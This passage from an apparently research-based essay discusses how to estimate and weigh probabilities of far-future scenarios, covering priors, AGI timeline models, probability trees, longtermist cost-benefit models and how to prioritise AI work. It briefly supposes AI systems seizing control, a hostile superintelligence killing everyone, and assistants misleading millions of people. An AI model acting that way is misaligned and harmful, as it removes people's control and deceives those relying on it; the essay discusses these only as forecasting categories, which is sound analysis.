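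Psychologists call an equal share of this kind an ignorance prior. If ten people enter a competition and you know nothing about their abilities, you might give each a 1 in 10 chance of winning. But *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* explains that the wording of a question can change how many possibilities people consider. They tend to think of two possibilities when asked how likely it is that the winner scored below 50, but three when asked about a score between 50 and 100.

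*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes earlier experiments in which people's probability estimates depended on how the question was worded. When asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, people gave estimates that leaned towards one half. When asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which means the same thing, they gave estimates that leaned towards one seventh.

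People also underestimate whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent on average. Another group saw a diagram without three of the causes, to which the first group had given 39 per cent in total. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47 per cent, but they gave it only 14.

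People tend to give a category a higher probability when its parts are named. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that students put the chance that a random American death had a natural cause at 58 per cent on average. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73 per cent. An essay that describes five ways for AI to take control and mentions stagnation in one line will therefore probably make AI control seem more likely than it should, and a detailed history of fallen empires could do the same for collapse.

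Evidence reduces the effect. Suppose somebody remembers n similar cases, k of which had the outcome in question, and adds one imaginary case for each of M possibilities. Their estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + M)

When people estimate the probability that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, the wording of the question can lead them to think of two possibilities (Sunday or another day) or seven (one for each day). If they remember no past weeks, they give Sunday a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second. If they remember seven weeks, and Sunday was the hottest day in one of them, the estimates are 22 and 14 per cent. If they remember 70 weeks, and Sunday was the hottest day in ten, the estimates are 15 and 14 per cent, so the wording hardly matters. There is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence or declined to, so estimates about the far future are close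 to the case where people remember no past weeks.

### Generating the categories

One way to find neglected possibilities is to list every combination of a few features. Haqq-Misra and colleagues did this for the world a thousand years from now, in an earlier paper in the same series as the simulation of collapsing civilisations. They described society by three features: whether resources are scarce, whether power belongs to one ruler, a few people, everyone or nobody, and whether society is hierarchical. That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 kinds of society. Five features of technology, such as where in space most of it is and whether anyone plans its development, can be combined in 360 ways, which makes 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible worlds.

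The researchers then scored pairs of features for consistency, from 0 to 3, and dropped every combination that contained a low-scoring pair. They decided, for instance, that a single ruler doesn't fit with a society without hierarchy. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair but made some mistakes, and the researchers made the final decisions. This left three kinds of society and eleven kinds of technology. The researchers checked which of these went together, merged similar ones, and ended up with ten scenarios.

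In one of the ten scenarios, sentient AI leaves Earth and builds enormous structures across the solar system. In another, people live by simple crafts long after high technology has faded. In a third, oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe. Only one scenario includes growth fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion.

Giving each of the ten scenarios a 10 per cent chance would be a mistake, because Haqq-Misra and his co-authors deliberately assign no probabilities and exclude human extinction from the start. The number of scenarios also depends on how finely they divided technology and which combinations they merged. Consistency checks can remove real possibilities. For example, none of the scenarios combines abundance with a single ruler, although an institution that used AI to keep permanent control might produce both. The method is better for suggesting categories than for showing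 that the list is complete.

### Learning from failed attempts

A more promising starting point is how long people have already tried to build advanced AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is the formula above with two possibilities, success and failure. Davidson applies it to AGI, in a version that covers only cognitive tasks. Researchers had tried and failed for 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was (0 + 1) / (64 + 2), or 1 in 66. The chance of failing in every one of the next 16 years is

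65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

which is about 80 per cent. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83 per cent, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99 per cent. The problem of equal shares arises again here because the rule starts by giving success and failure equal probability.

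His solution is to choose a more realistic chance of success for the first attempt. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next attempt is

1 / (N + n)

and the chance of failing on all of the next k attempts is

(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + k)

To choose N, Davidson looks at how long similar projects took. For example, of 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that serious scientific fields pursued, half took 75 years or less. He also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He calls all these arguments fairly weak, but uses them to put the first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. With N at 300 and n at 64, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4 per cent.

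Davidson then measures attempts by research effort or computing power instead of years. Both were growing fast, so many more attempts would occur before 2036. The table shows the resulting chances of AGI by then, for low, central and high values of the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
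| A fixed percentage increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A fixed percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

In his central estimate, Davidson gives each version an initial weight of 30 per cent and reserves 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8 per cent. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Davidson's central estimates are about 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give from 5 to 35 per cent by 2100.

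Past failures to build AGI are only weak evidence about how soon it will arrive. If AGI had a 1 in 300 chance in the first year of research, 64 years without success lower the next year's chance only to 1 in 364. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must have been relying mainly on a belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, which they would have held even before research began.

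A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called it useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of separate attempts, each equally likely to succeed. But he argues that his results come from his inputs, and that other ways of modelling the same beliefs would give similar answers. This is a good reply to the complaint about separate attempts, but the choice of N is still subjective.

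The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately ignores how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Nobody built AGI in the next five years, which lowers the yearly chance in the calendar version from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. But AI also improved much faster over that period than most forecasters in the tournament expected, and the formula doesn't include that progress. His estimates were therefore a reasonable starting point in 2021, but they summarize the evidence available in 2026 poorly.

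With N at 300, the formula gives about a 73 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI by the year 3000, and over 96 per cent within 10,000 years. Reserving 10 per cent at the start for AGI being impossible lowers these figures to about 64 and 85 per cent. A 20 per cent chance by 2100 is therefore compatible with thinking that AGI will probably arrive eventually. All these figures assume that people keep trying to build it, so they don't measure how likely stagnation or collapse is.

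A different starting point is to give every century an equal chance of being the most important, which seems to make an important role for this one very unlikely. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, this century's chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance at 15 to 30 per cent. He replies that this century is far from typical, since the world economy grew more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will found a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the chance that it happens in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. That is still roughly a hundred times lower than his estimate, and he relies on evidence about AI to justify the higher figure.

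### Multiplying the steps

In his critique of Gloor, Vinding uses an invented calculation to show how much they disagree. He supposes that Gloor's argument has eight steps, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them. The probabilities he attributes to Gloor, all between 0.93 and 0.99, give a product of about 0.77. Probabilities closer to Vinding's own, between 0.01 and 0.4, give about 0.00000004. He says he picked the individual numbers more or less at random, and that only their general range reflects the disagreement.

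| Probabilities for the eight steps | Product |
|---|---|
| Vinding's figures for Gloor | 0.77 |
| Three quarters for each step | 0.1 |
| One half for each step | 0.004 |
| Vinding's figures for himself | 0.00000004 |

The two extreme results differ by a factor of about 20 million, although the probabilities for a single step differ by a factor of only about eight on average. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about the conclusion. Vinding argues that even somebody who finds every step quite likely, at 0.75, should give the whole scenario only a 10 per cent chance.

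Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Vinding's version makes the probability of each step depend only on the step before it, which is right only if the earlier steps make no further difference. Suppose A is "AI can do research", B is "AI improves itself quickly" and C is "one AI overpowers everyone else". Someone who doubts that AI can ever do research may also doubt that it could overpower anyone, but they have to estimate the probability of C as if AI already did research and was improving itself quickly. If they apply their general doubts about AI at every step, they count those doubts three times.

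An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose intelligence is either so powerful that each of eight steps has a 90 per cent chance, or so limited that each has a 10 per cent chance, and you think these two possibilities are equally likely. Judged alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying eight of these gives 0.4 per cent. But the correct answer is

½ × 0.9⁸ + ½ × 0.1⁸ = 22 per cent

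which is about 55 times higher. If the first few steps came true, you would become much more confident that intelligence is powerful and would expect the remaining steps to follow.

Some steps may also be unnecessary. Vinding's chain leads to a single machine in control, which an AI-centred future in the broad sense doesn't require. If each of the eight steps has a probability of 0.75 and two of them are unnecessary, the product rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

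Other routes to the same outcome can raise its probability even more. Three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, because the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one route has estimated the probability of that route alone, and the outcome may be more likely than that.

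The number of steps in a forecast depends partly on who writes them down. If you split a step with a 75 per cent chance into two and give each half 75 per cent, the chance of both drops to 56 per cent, even though the argument hasn't changed. To keep the total at 75 per cent, each half should get about 87 per cent. Critics can make any forecast look improbable this way, including a forecast of permanent stagnation. For example, they can say it requires that growth fades, that every country keeps stagnating, that nobody can build AI with the tools already available, and that all this remains true for thousands of years.

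Davidson tested a related worry by modelling AGI as a sequence of goals that researchers have to achieve in order. Success in the early decades became much less likely, but after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his simpler model. He didn't know how many goals remained in 2020, and the model allowed for the possibility that there was only one.

None of this makes Gloor's narrow scenario more likely, since it does require several things to happen together. Karnofsky's 2021 reasoning is a better example of how to multiply probabilities, because it uses only three estimates and each assumes that the earlier events happened. He gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that also happened, he thought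 there was at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying these gives at least 1 in 6.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will arrive often seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions or assumptions. Some give a date that assumes AGI will arrive at all. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2060.

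The 2060 date is a median that assumes AGI arrives this century. The forecaster gives that a 70 per cent chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2060 is half of that, or 35 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only later.

Forecasts also depend on definitions. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and another, with stricter criteria, about the first general AI system, and neither is about superintelligence. Anyone who quotes a date from the site needs to say which question it answers.

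Small differences in a question's wording can change the answer a great deal. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. People seem to picture something different when they think about whole jobs.

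The survey asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That is sensible for a question about AI, but it excludes most stagnation and collapse, so treating the answers as the overall probability of the AI category leaves those scenarios out. If someone gives AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by some date on that assumption, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something stops science first, their overall figure should be 72 per cent, assuming AI can't arrive once science has stopped.

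Estimating the probability of an AI-centred future requires more than an accurate forecast of AGI. It also requires estimating how likely AGI is to lead to superintelligence, and how likely superintelligence is to replace people as the main influence on events.

### The chance that present trends continue

A forecast for 2100 can be turned into a yearly probability. Clancy needed one to estimate the value of scientific research, since past trends are a useful guide only while the world goes on roughly as it has. He calls this pattern an "epistemic regime". It would end with transformative AI, extinction, a collapse of civilisation or anything else that made the effects of policies too hard to predict.

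Clancy's calculation begins with the forecasting tournament, whose participants estimated the chances of extinction, other great catastrophes and at least one year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. He leaves out biological catastrophes, which he models separately, and calculates that the remaining forecasts imply a 0.05 to 0.7 per cent chance each year of leaving the present regime. He thinks this range is too low, because it counts only some of the ways the world could change and because forecasts that stop at 2100 may be a poor guide to later centuries.

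His own estimate has three parts:

- For transformative AI, he uses 1.6 per cent a year. Members of an Open Philanthropy panel had given AGI between a 10 and a 45 per cent chance by 2043, and 1.6 per cent a year for 20 years comes to about 27.5 per cent.
- For extinction from other causes, he subtracts Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6. That leaves 1 in 15 over about a century, or 0.08 per cent a year.
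- For a major break in economic growth, he uses 0.3 per cent a year, because an economic study found only one such break in roughly 300 years.

These add up to about 2 per cent a year, so the chance of remaining in the present regime for another year is 98 per cent. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that becomes

0.98⁷⁷ = 21 per cent

At the tournament's rates, the chance would be between 58 and 96 per cent.

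The three yearly rates also give a probability for each outcome, if they stay constant and each possible change prevents the others. On those assumptions, there is about an 81 per cent chance that AI eventually ends the regime. The chance that it does so by 2100 is 64 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an economic break and 3 per cent for extinction from another catastrophe, which leaves a 21 per cent chance that the regime is still in place. But AI might cause an economic break, in which case Clancy has counted some futures twice.

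This calculation is too simple for the far future. If the present regime has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 600 million. At 0.05 per cent a year, it is 61 per cent. Clancy wanted a rate for discounting the distant effects of research and deliberately chose one that gives them little weight. He did not need to know which rate would still be right in the year 3000, but anyone forecasting the far future does.

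### A worked tree

A probability tree combines the different kinds of evidence by splitting the forecast into a few questions, taken in order. It needs a fixed date, because a world that hasn't built superintelligence by 2100 may do so later. The tree here is for the kind of civilisation that exists in the year 3000, and all its inputs are invented for illustration.

1. Set aside 10 per cent for futures that none of the questions anticipate. The other 90 per cent goes through the remaining steps.
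2. Does a catastrophe unrelated to superintelligence permanently end civilisation first? Give this 5 per cent.
3. If not, does anybody build superintelligence by 3000? Give this 75 per cent.
4. If somebody does, are AI systems the main influence on events in 3000? Give this 80 per cent. In a fifth of those cases, one or a few systems with fixed goals are in control.
5. If nobody builds superintelligence, has civilisation stagnated or kept collapsing? Give this 70 per cent. In the other 30 per cent, people are still making steady progress without it.

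The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The probability that AI systems are the main influence is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 51.3 per cent.

| Outcome in the year 3000 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Many AI systems are the main influence | 41.0% |
| One or a few AI systems with fixed goals are in control | 10.3% |
| Somebody has built superintelligence, but people remain in charge | 12.8% |
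| Stagnation or repeated collapse | 15.0% |
| Steady progress without superintelligence | 6.4% |
| An earlier permanent catastrophe | 4.5% |
| Something else | 10.0% |

On these numbers, the chance of an AI-centred future is about 51 per cent in the broad sense but only 10 per cent in the narrow sense.

The 10 per cent for "something else" is the hardest number to justify, since nobody can list what it contains. The car experiment suggests that most people would make it too small. A rough check is to ask how much of today's world someone in 1026 could have fitted into the categories they had thought of. The answer might justify a much larger share, although broad categories such as extinction or stagnation would have made sense even then. If the share rose to 30 per cent and the other answers stayed the same, the chance of an AI-centred future would fall to 40 per cent.

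Changing one answer at a time shows which disagreements matter most. Doubling the chance of an earlier permanent catastrophe to 10 per cent lowers the probability of an AI-centred future only from 51 to 49 per cent. Lowering the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 75 to 50 per cent reduces that probability to 34 per cent. Giving people an even chance of remaining in charge after building superintelligence reduces it to 32 per cent. Research on whether superintelligence would take over from people could therefore change this forecast as much as research on whether anyone will build it.

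The order of the questions may also affect the answers. One way to check is to build a second tree that starts with "Are people still in charge in 3000?" and then moves to whether anybody has built superintelligence. If the second tree gives an AI-centred future 30 per cent instead of 51, the answers are inconsistent, and at least some of them have to change. Davidson does something similar when he adjusts his inputs because their results seem unreasonable. Such adjustments could make the tree agree with whatever somebody already believed, so it helps to write down the reason for each one.

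The probabilities in the tree should also change as time passes. Suppose half of the 75 per cent chance of building superintelligence by 3000 falls before 2100. If no one has built it by 2100, that 37.5 per cent is ruled out. Building it later accounts for 37.5 of the remaining 62.5 percentage points, so the chance of superintelligence by 3000 falls to 60 per cent. If the other answers stay the same, the probability of an AI-centred future falls from 51 to 41 per cent.

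## From the probability of a scenario to the effort it deserves

A forecast like the tree for the year 3000 gives only probabilities. Two people who agree on all of them could still spend their money very differently if they disagree about how much is at stake in each future or how much anyone can change it.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a charity is deciding where its next million dollars would do the most good. It considers three kinds of future and first assumes that the money would shift the odds equally in each, so it sets leverage at 1 for all three. The numbers are invented.

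| Scenario | Probability | Stakes | Weight if leverage is 1 everywhere | Weight if leverage in the first row is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system takes control and keeps its goals | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| People and many AI systems share power | 55% | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 40% | 10 | 4 | 4 |

If leverage is equal across the scenarios, the least likely one carries about two thirds of the total weight. If the money does only a fifth as much good there, perhaps because nobody knows how to influence such a system, its share drops to 28 per cent and shared power carries the most weight. Shared power moves ahead once leverage in the least likely scenario falls below 44 per cent of leverage under shared power.

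The result also depends on how much the stakes differ. If several powers could divide up space permanently, the stakes of shared power might also be 1,000. Its weight would then be 550, eleven times that of the single system.

These weights apply only to the next million dollars. As people spend more on a scenario, they use up the best opportunities and leverage falls. If doubling the money spent on a scenario halves the effect of the next dollar, everyone's combined spending should be divided in proportion to the weights, which in the first case means 66, 29 and 5 per cent. If governments and companies already spend more than 66 per cent on the single-system scenario, a small charity should put its money elsewhere, even though that scenario has the highest weight.

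### One bet or several futures

Some people focus on a single powerful AI because influencing one system seems easier than influencing thousands. Vinding replies that they would have to identify the system in advance and could easily choose the wrong one. If they had a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, the value of the million dollars in the example would fall from 50 to 5.

Suppose that spending the money on better institutions has 0.3 times as much leverage but helps in all three futures. It is then worth 0.3 × (50 + 22 + 4), or 22.8. The bet on one system would be worth more only if the chance of picking the right system were at least 46 per cent. Better institutions might do very little if one AI took control within weeks. But even if their leverage in that scenario were only 0.03, spending on them would be worth 9.3.

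Vinding suggests using laws and social values to influence many decision-makers at once. He also thinks people may be too quick to concentrate on futures where AI develops very fast. Values could also become permanent after slow development, and in that case people might have a better chance of succeeding and of avoiding accidental harm. He claims only that fast scenarios don't obviously deserve more effort than slow ones.

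His objection is strongest against attempts to influence one particular company or machine. Researchers who publish a way of making AI safer don't have to guess who will win, since any developer could use it. They are betting on a type of technology, which is much less risky than betting on one system.

### Whether to spend now or save

The charity could also keep its money for later. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) examines the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live at the most important time in history. MacAskill measures a time's influence by the expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. He counts recruiting more people who want to help others impartially as a form of investing.

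At a real return of 5 per cent a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the world economy's growth rate, their share of the world economy grows sevenfold. MacAskill therefore thinks that people who care about the far future should generally save, unless their present opportunities are exceptionally good.

He gives that exception a very low prior, the probability to assign before looking at the evidence. If people settle even 0.1 per cent of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may live after us. The chance that a randomly chosen one of them is among the million most influential would be 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion future people, it would be 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill says a randomised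 trial with a barely statistically significant result supplies a factor of about 3. Someone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should therefore suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that this framing assumes humanity will survive. People who call our time the hinge of history usually do so because they think humanity might soon die out. If we knew that a trillion trillion people would come after us, preventing extinction would no longer be urgent.

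The prior changes once the size of the future is uncertain. Let N be the number of people living now or later, in millions. Mogensen shows that the prior should be the average value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average value of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people in the current generation are the last. In that case one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential, so the prior is at least

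0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. The whole increase comes from futures that end soon, so it doesn't make us any more likely to be the most influential members of a civilisation that lasts. But people worried about extinction want to prevent those early endings, so Mogensen's version of the question fits their claim better.

Karnofsky points out that anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years must also think we are among the very earliest people, which makes an unusual role for us less surprising. To get from his starting point of 1 in 1,000 to his own estimate, he needs evidence that favours the claim by a factor of a few hundred. That is a lot, but far less than MacAskill's factor of 10 million, and the arguments about AI might conceivably provide it.

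MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual, since everyone still lives on one planet and technology is advancing exceptionally fast. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but they don't favour this century over the next ten. His 2025 estimate of how much this century's events will determine is closer to Karnofsky's view than to his own earlier one.

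He also argues that people have become more influential as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and would probably have spent a fortune on the wrong things. Our descendants may think the same of us. Mogensen answers that the value of investing may have risen just as quickly, in which case the trend doesn't help us decide whether to spend or invest. Mogensen also finds the distinction between the two unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing but seems to count a lasting change in a society's values as spending.

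Saving also fails if AI settles the future before anyone spends the money. Suppose that each year has a 2 per cent chance of making the savings useless, the rate Clancy uses for the end of the present regime. The chance that they are still useful after 200 years is then 1.8 per cent. The savings would on average be worth about 300 times their original purchasing power, but only 0.13 times their original share of the world economy, if we count them as worth zero in the futures where they are useless. Saving would therefore make sense for a project with a fixed cost, such as a piece of research, but not for a political contest, where the outcome depends on how much everyone else has.

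### Influence that fades

Even effective work does little for the far future if later events cancel its effects. Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. He considers attempts to put the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in, which make a lasting difference only if both states would persist. For example, preventing extinction now makes no difference in the year 50,000 if humanity dies out before then anyway, or if another species would have replaced us by then if we had gone extinct.

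Tarsney calls events that cancel the difference in either of these ways "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Let p be the amount by which a project raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and v the yearly value of civilisation. If people never leave the solar system, the project's far-future value is roughly

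p × v / r

If they settle space at a constant speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. While they are still filling the galaxy, the project's value is proportional to

p × ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6p / r⁴

Making nullifying events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the value of the project by about 10,000.

Tarsney compares two uses of a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. The effect of spending it on reducing extinction risk is much less certain, and he uses deliberately pessimistic numbers. He assumes that all of humanity working for a thousand years could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that people start settling space in a thousand years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light,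 and average 300 million inhabitants per star. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of public health.

| Nullifying events | If people settle space | If people stay in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
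| 1 per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, reducing extinction risk is the better choice if nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. Without space settlement, they would have to happen less than once every 83 million years. That second threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If a million dollars reduced the risk by one in ten billion and civilisation on Earth became 100 times as valuable, the threshold would fall to once every 170 years.

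Uncertainty strengthens the case for focusing on the far future in this model. If someone gives space settlement only a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance to nullifying events being as rare as one per million years, reducing extinction risk is still worth 47 times as much as public health. But nearly all of that value depends on both being true, which has a one in a million chance, and even then the grant will almost certainly make no difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if people are willing to act on such tiny probabilities, but he isn't sure they should be.

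The value of p is tiny partly because it covers only one grant. Under the same assumptions, humanity's combined effort changes its chance of survival by one percentage point, which few people would call negligible. The low probability of a vast and stable future is a more serious problem, because that probability doesn't rise when more people contribute.

Tarsney also infers that reducing extinction risk may do more good than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without our help. This reasoning counts against the broad work that Vinding favours, unless a reform comes shortly before AI makes institutions permanent.

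### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if every future century is very dangerous, reducing the danger in this one is worth much less than people assume. Tarsney cites Thorstad's 2022 case against the "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for a dangerous period that a civilisation passes through before it becomes safe.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

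(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this is 4. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the value would rise to 1/r, which is 5. The gain is

1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1

so saving humanity from every danger this century is worth exactly one century, whatever the level of risk. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01/r. That comes to a full century if the risk is 1 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. People who think the world is extremely dangerous, and always will be, should therefore value each percentage point less than optimists do.

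The answer is very different if the risk later falls. In the next table, the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for some time and then drops to 0.01 per cent.

| How long the risk stays at 20% per century | Value of removing this century's risk, in centuries |
|---|---|
| One century | 2,000 |
| Five centuries | 820 |
| Twenty centuries | 30 |
| For ever | 1 |

The fall in risk also has to be steep. If the risk dropped to 1 per cent after one century, removing this century's risk would be worth only 20 centuries. These figures treat all centuries as equally valuable, so they leave out the gains from settling space. But a risk of 20 per cent per century is about 16 times the break-even rate for reducing extinction risk in Tarsney's settlement model, so the argument would still fail on his pessimistic numbers if expansion were included.

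### Whether lock-in would make the future safe

Spreading to other planets may reduce the danger less than many people expect. It would protect humanity from asteroids, but MacAskill thinks a hostile superintelligence would not find it much harder to kill everyone in two planetary systems than in one. Tarsney adds that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so later technology may bring new ones.

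AI lock-in is a better candidate. An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years has about a 0.007 per cent chance of failing each century, slightly lower than the later risk in the table. If AI made such an institution possible this century, and the institution protected humanity for as long as it lasted, the danger would fall as steeply as the argument requires.

Lock-in doesn't have to be likely for this to matter. Suppose someone sees a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.01 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 201 centuries on average. The constant-risk calculation greatly reduces the value of present work for someone who used to be sure of later safety, but that value is small only for people who are almost certain that the danger will continue.

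Relying on lock-in has two difficulties. First, a permanent tyranny could also keep the risk of extinction low, so a safe future is valuable only if the institution that protects it has decent values. Second, an institution could prevent new dangers only if nobody could defy it. Someone who expects power to stay widely dispersed, as Vinding does, needs another reason to expect lasting safety, such as treaties that AI systems enforce.

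Lock-in also doesn't favour work on AI over work on other dangers that could end humanity first. If extinction risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, preventing one percentage point of risk this century adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, whether the risk comes from a pathogen or an AI. The case for putting AI first still depends on AI being a larger part of the risk, on AI risk being easier to reduce, or on the chance to influence which values last.

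### Choosing what to work on

People who prioritize AI still have to choose what to do about it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) uses three possible paths to show how that choice depends on the order in which AI changes the world.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. Institutions would still look much as they do now, so the most useful preparations might be automating safety research and planning a coordinated slowdown. If AI first speeds up the economy, people will learn to manage human-level systems by trial and error, while some become enormously rich and others lose their jobs. Laws for AI agents and a healthy balance of power would then matter more. If AI instead first changes how people find information and make decisions, later problems could become much easier to solve, or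 millions of people could end up relying on assistants that mislead them.

It may be reasonable to prepare for the silent explosion even if it is unlikely, because few other people would do so, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world in which it happened would be fairly predictable. In the weight formula, high stakes and leverage would make up for the low probability.

Forethought finds the case for this bet weak, though it doesn't call the bet clearly wrong. Technology rarely advances in huge jumps, and AI systems already seem close to causing large changes in the economy and in how people make decisions. These early changes are also easier to predict than the later ones, and only people today can work on them. Once AI can do research, it may do far more work on the later problems than people could now.

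That last argument assumes that people can trust AI to do the research. In a silent explosion they might have to rely on it before they had learned to check its work, so some early effort on how to check it seems worthwhile on any path. Forethought also suggests that people might change the order of events, for example by speeding up tools that help governments cooperate. This would shift probability from one scenario to another, an effect that the basic weight formula leaves out.

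The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* sets out the arguments for and against a focus on AI for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. The arguments in favour include the danger that harmful values become permanent and the possibility that AI could cause vast suffering even without such lock-in, for instance through artificial minds or expanded factory farming. There may also be a temporary chance to influence the technology now.

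One of the essay's arguments against working on AI is that a small group of altruists is unlikely to be able to redirect an industry driven by strong economic and strategic pressures. AI already receives intense attention, and it is unclear which actions would reduce suffering. Better methods for making AI do what people want could even help somebody misuse it.

Doubt about whether an action helps or harms can greatly reduce its leverage. A project with a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equally large harm has only a fifth of the expected effect it would have if it were certain to help. That reduction is enough to produce the reversal in the first table, where leverage of 0.2 puts the single AI system behind shared power.

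The essay recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything, and suggests building a community around AI governance that aims to reduce suffering. It also names neglected research topics, such as suffering in artificial minds and cooperation between AI systems. These suggestions partly address the concern it raises about attention, because a crowded field can still contain subjects that almost nobody studies.

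Vinding similarly favours flexible resources, such as money and a larger movement, which people could use once they understand the problem better. This is sensible if AI develops over many decades, but if it develops within a few years, the movement might still be recruiting when the most important decisions are made.

### Accountability now

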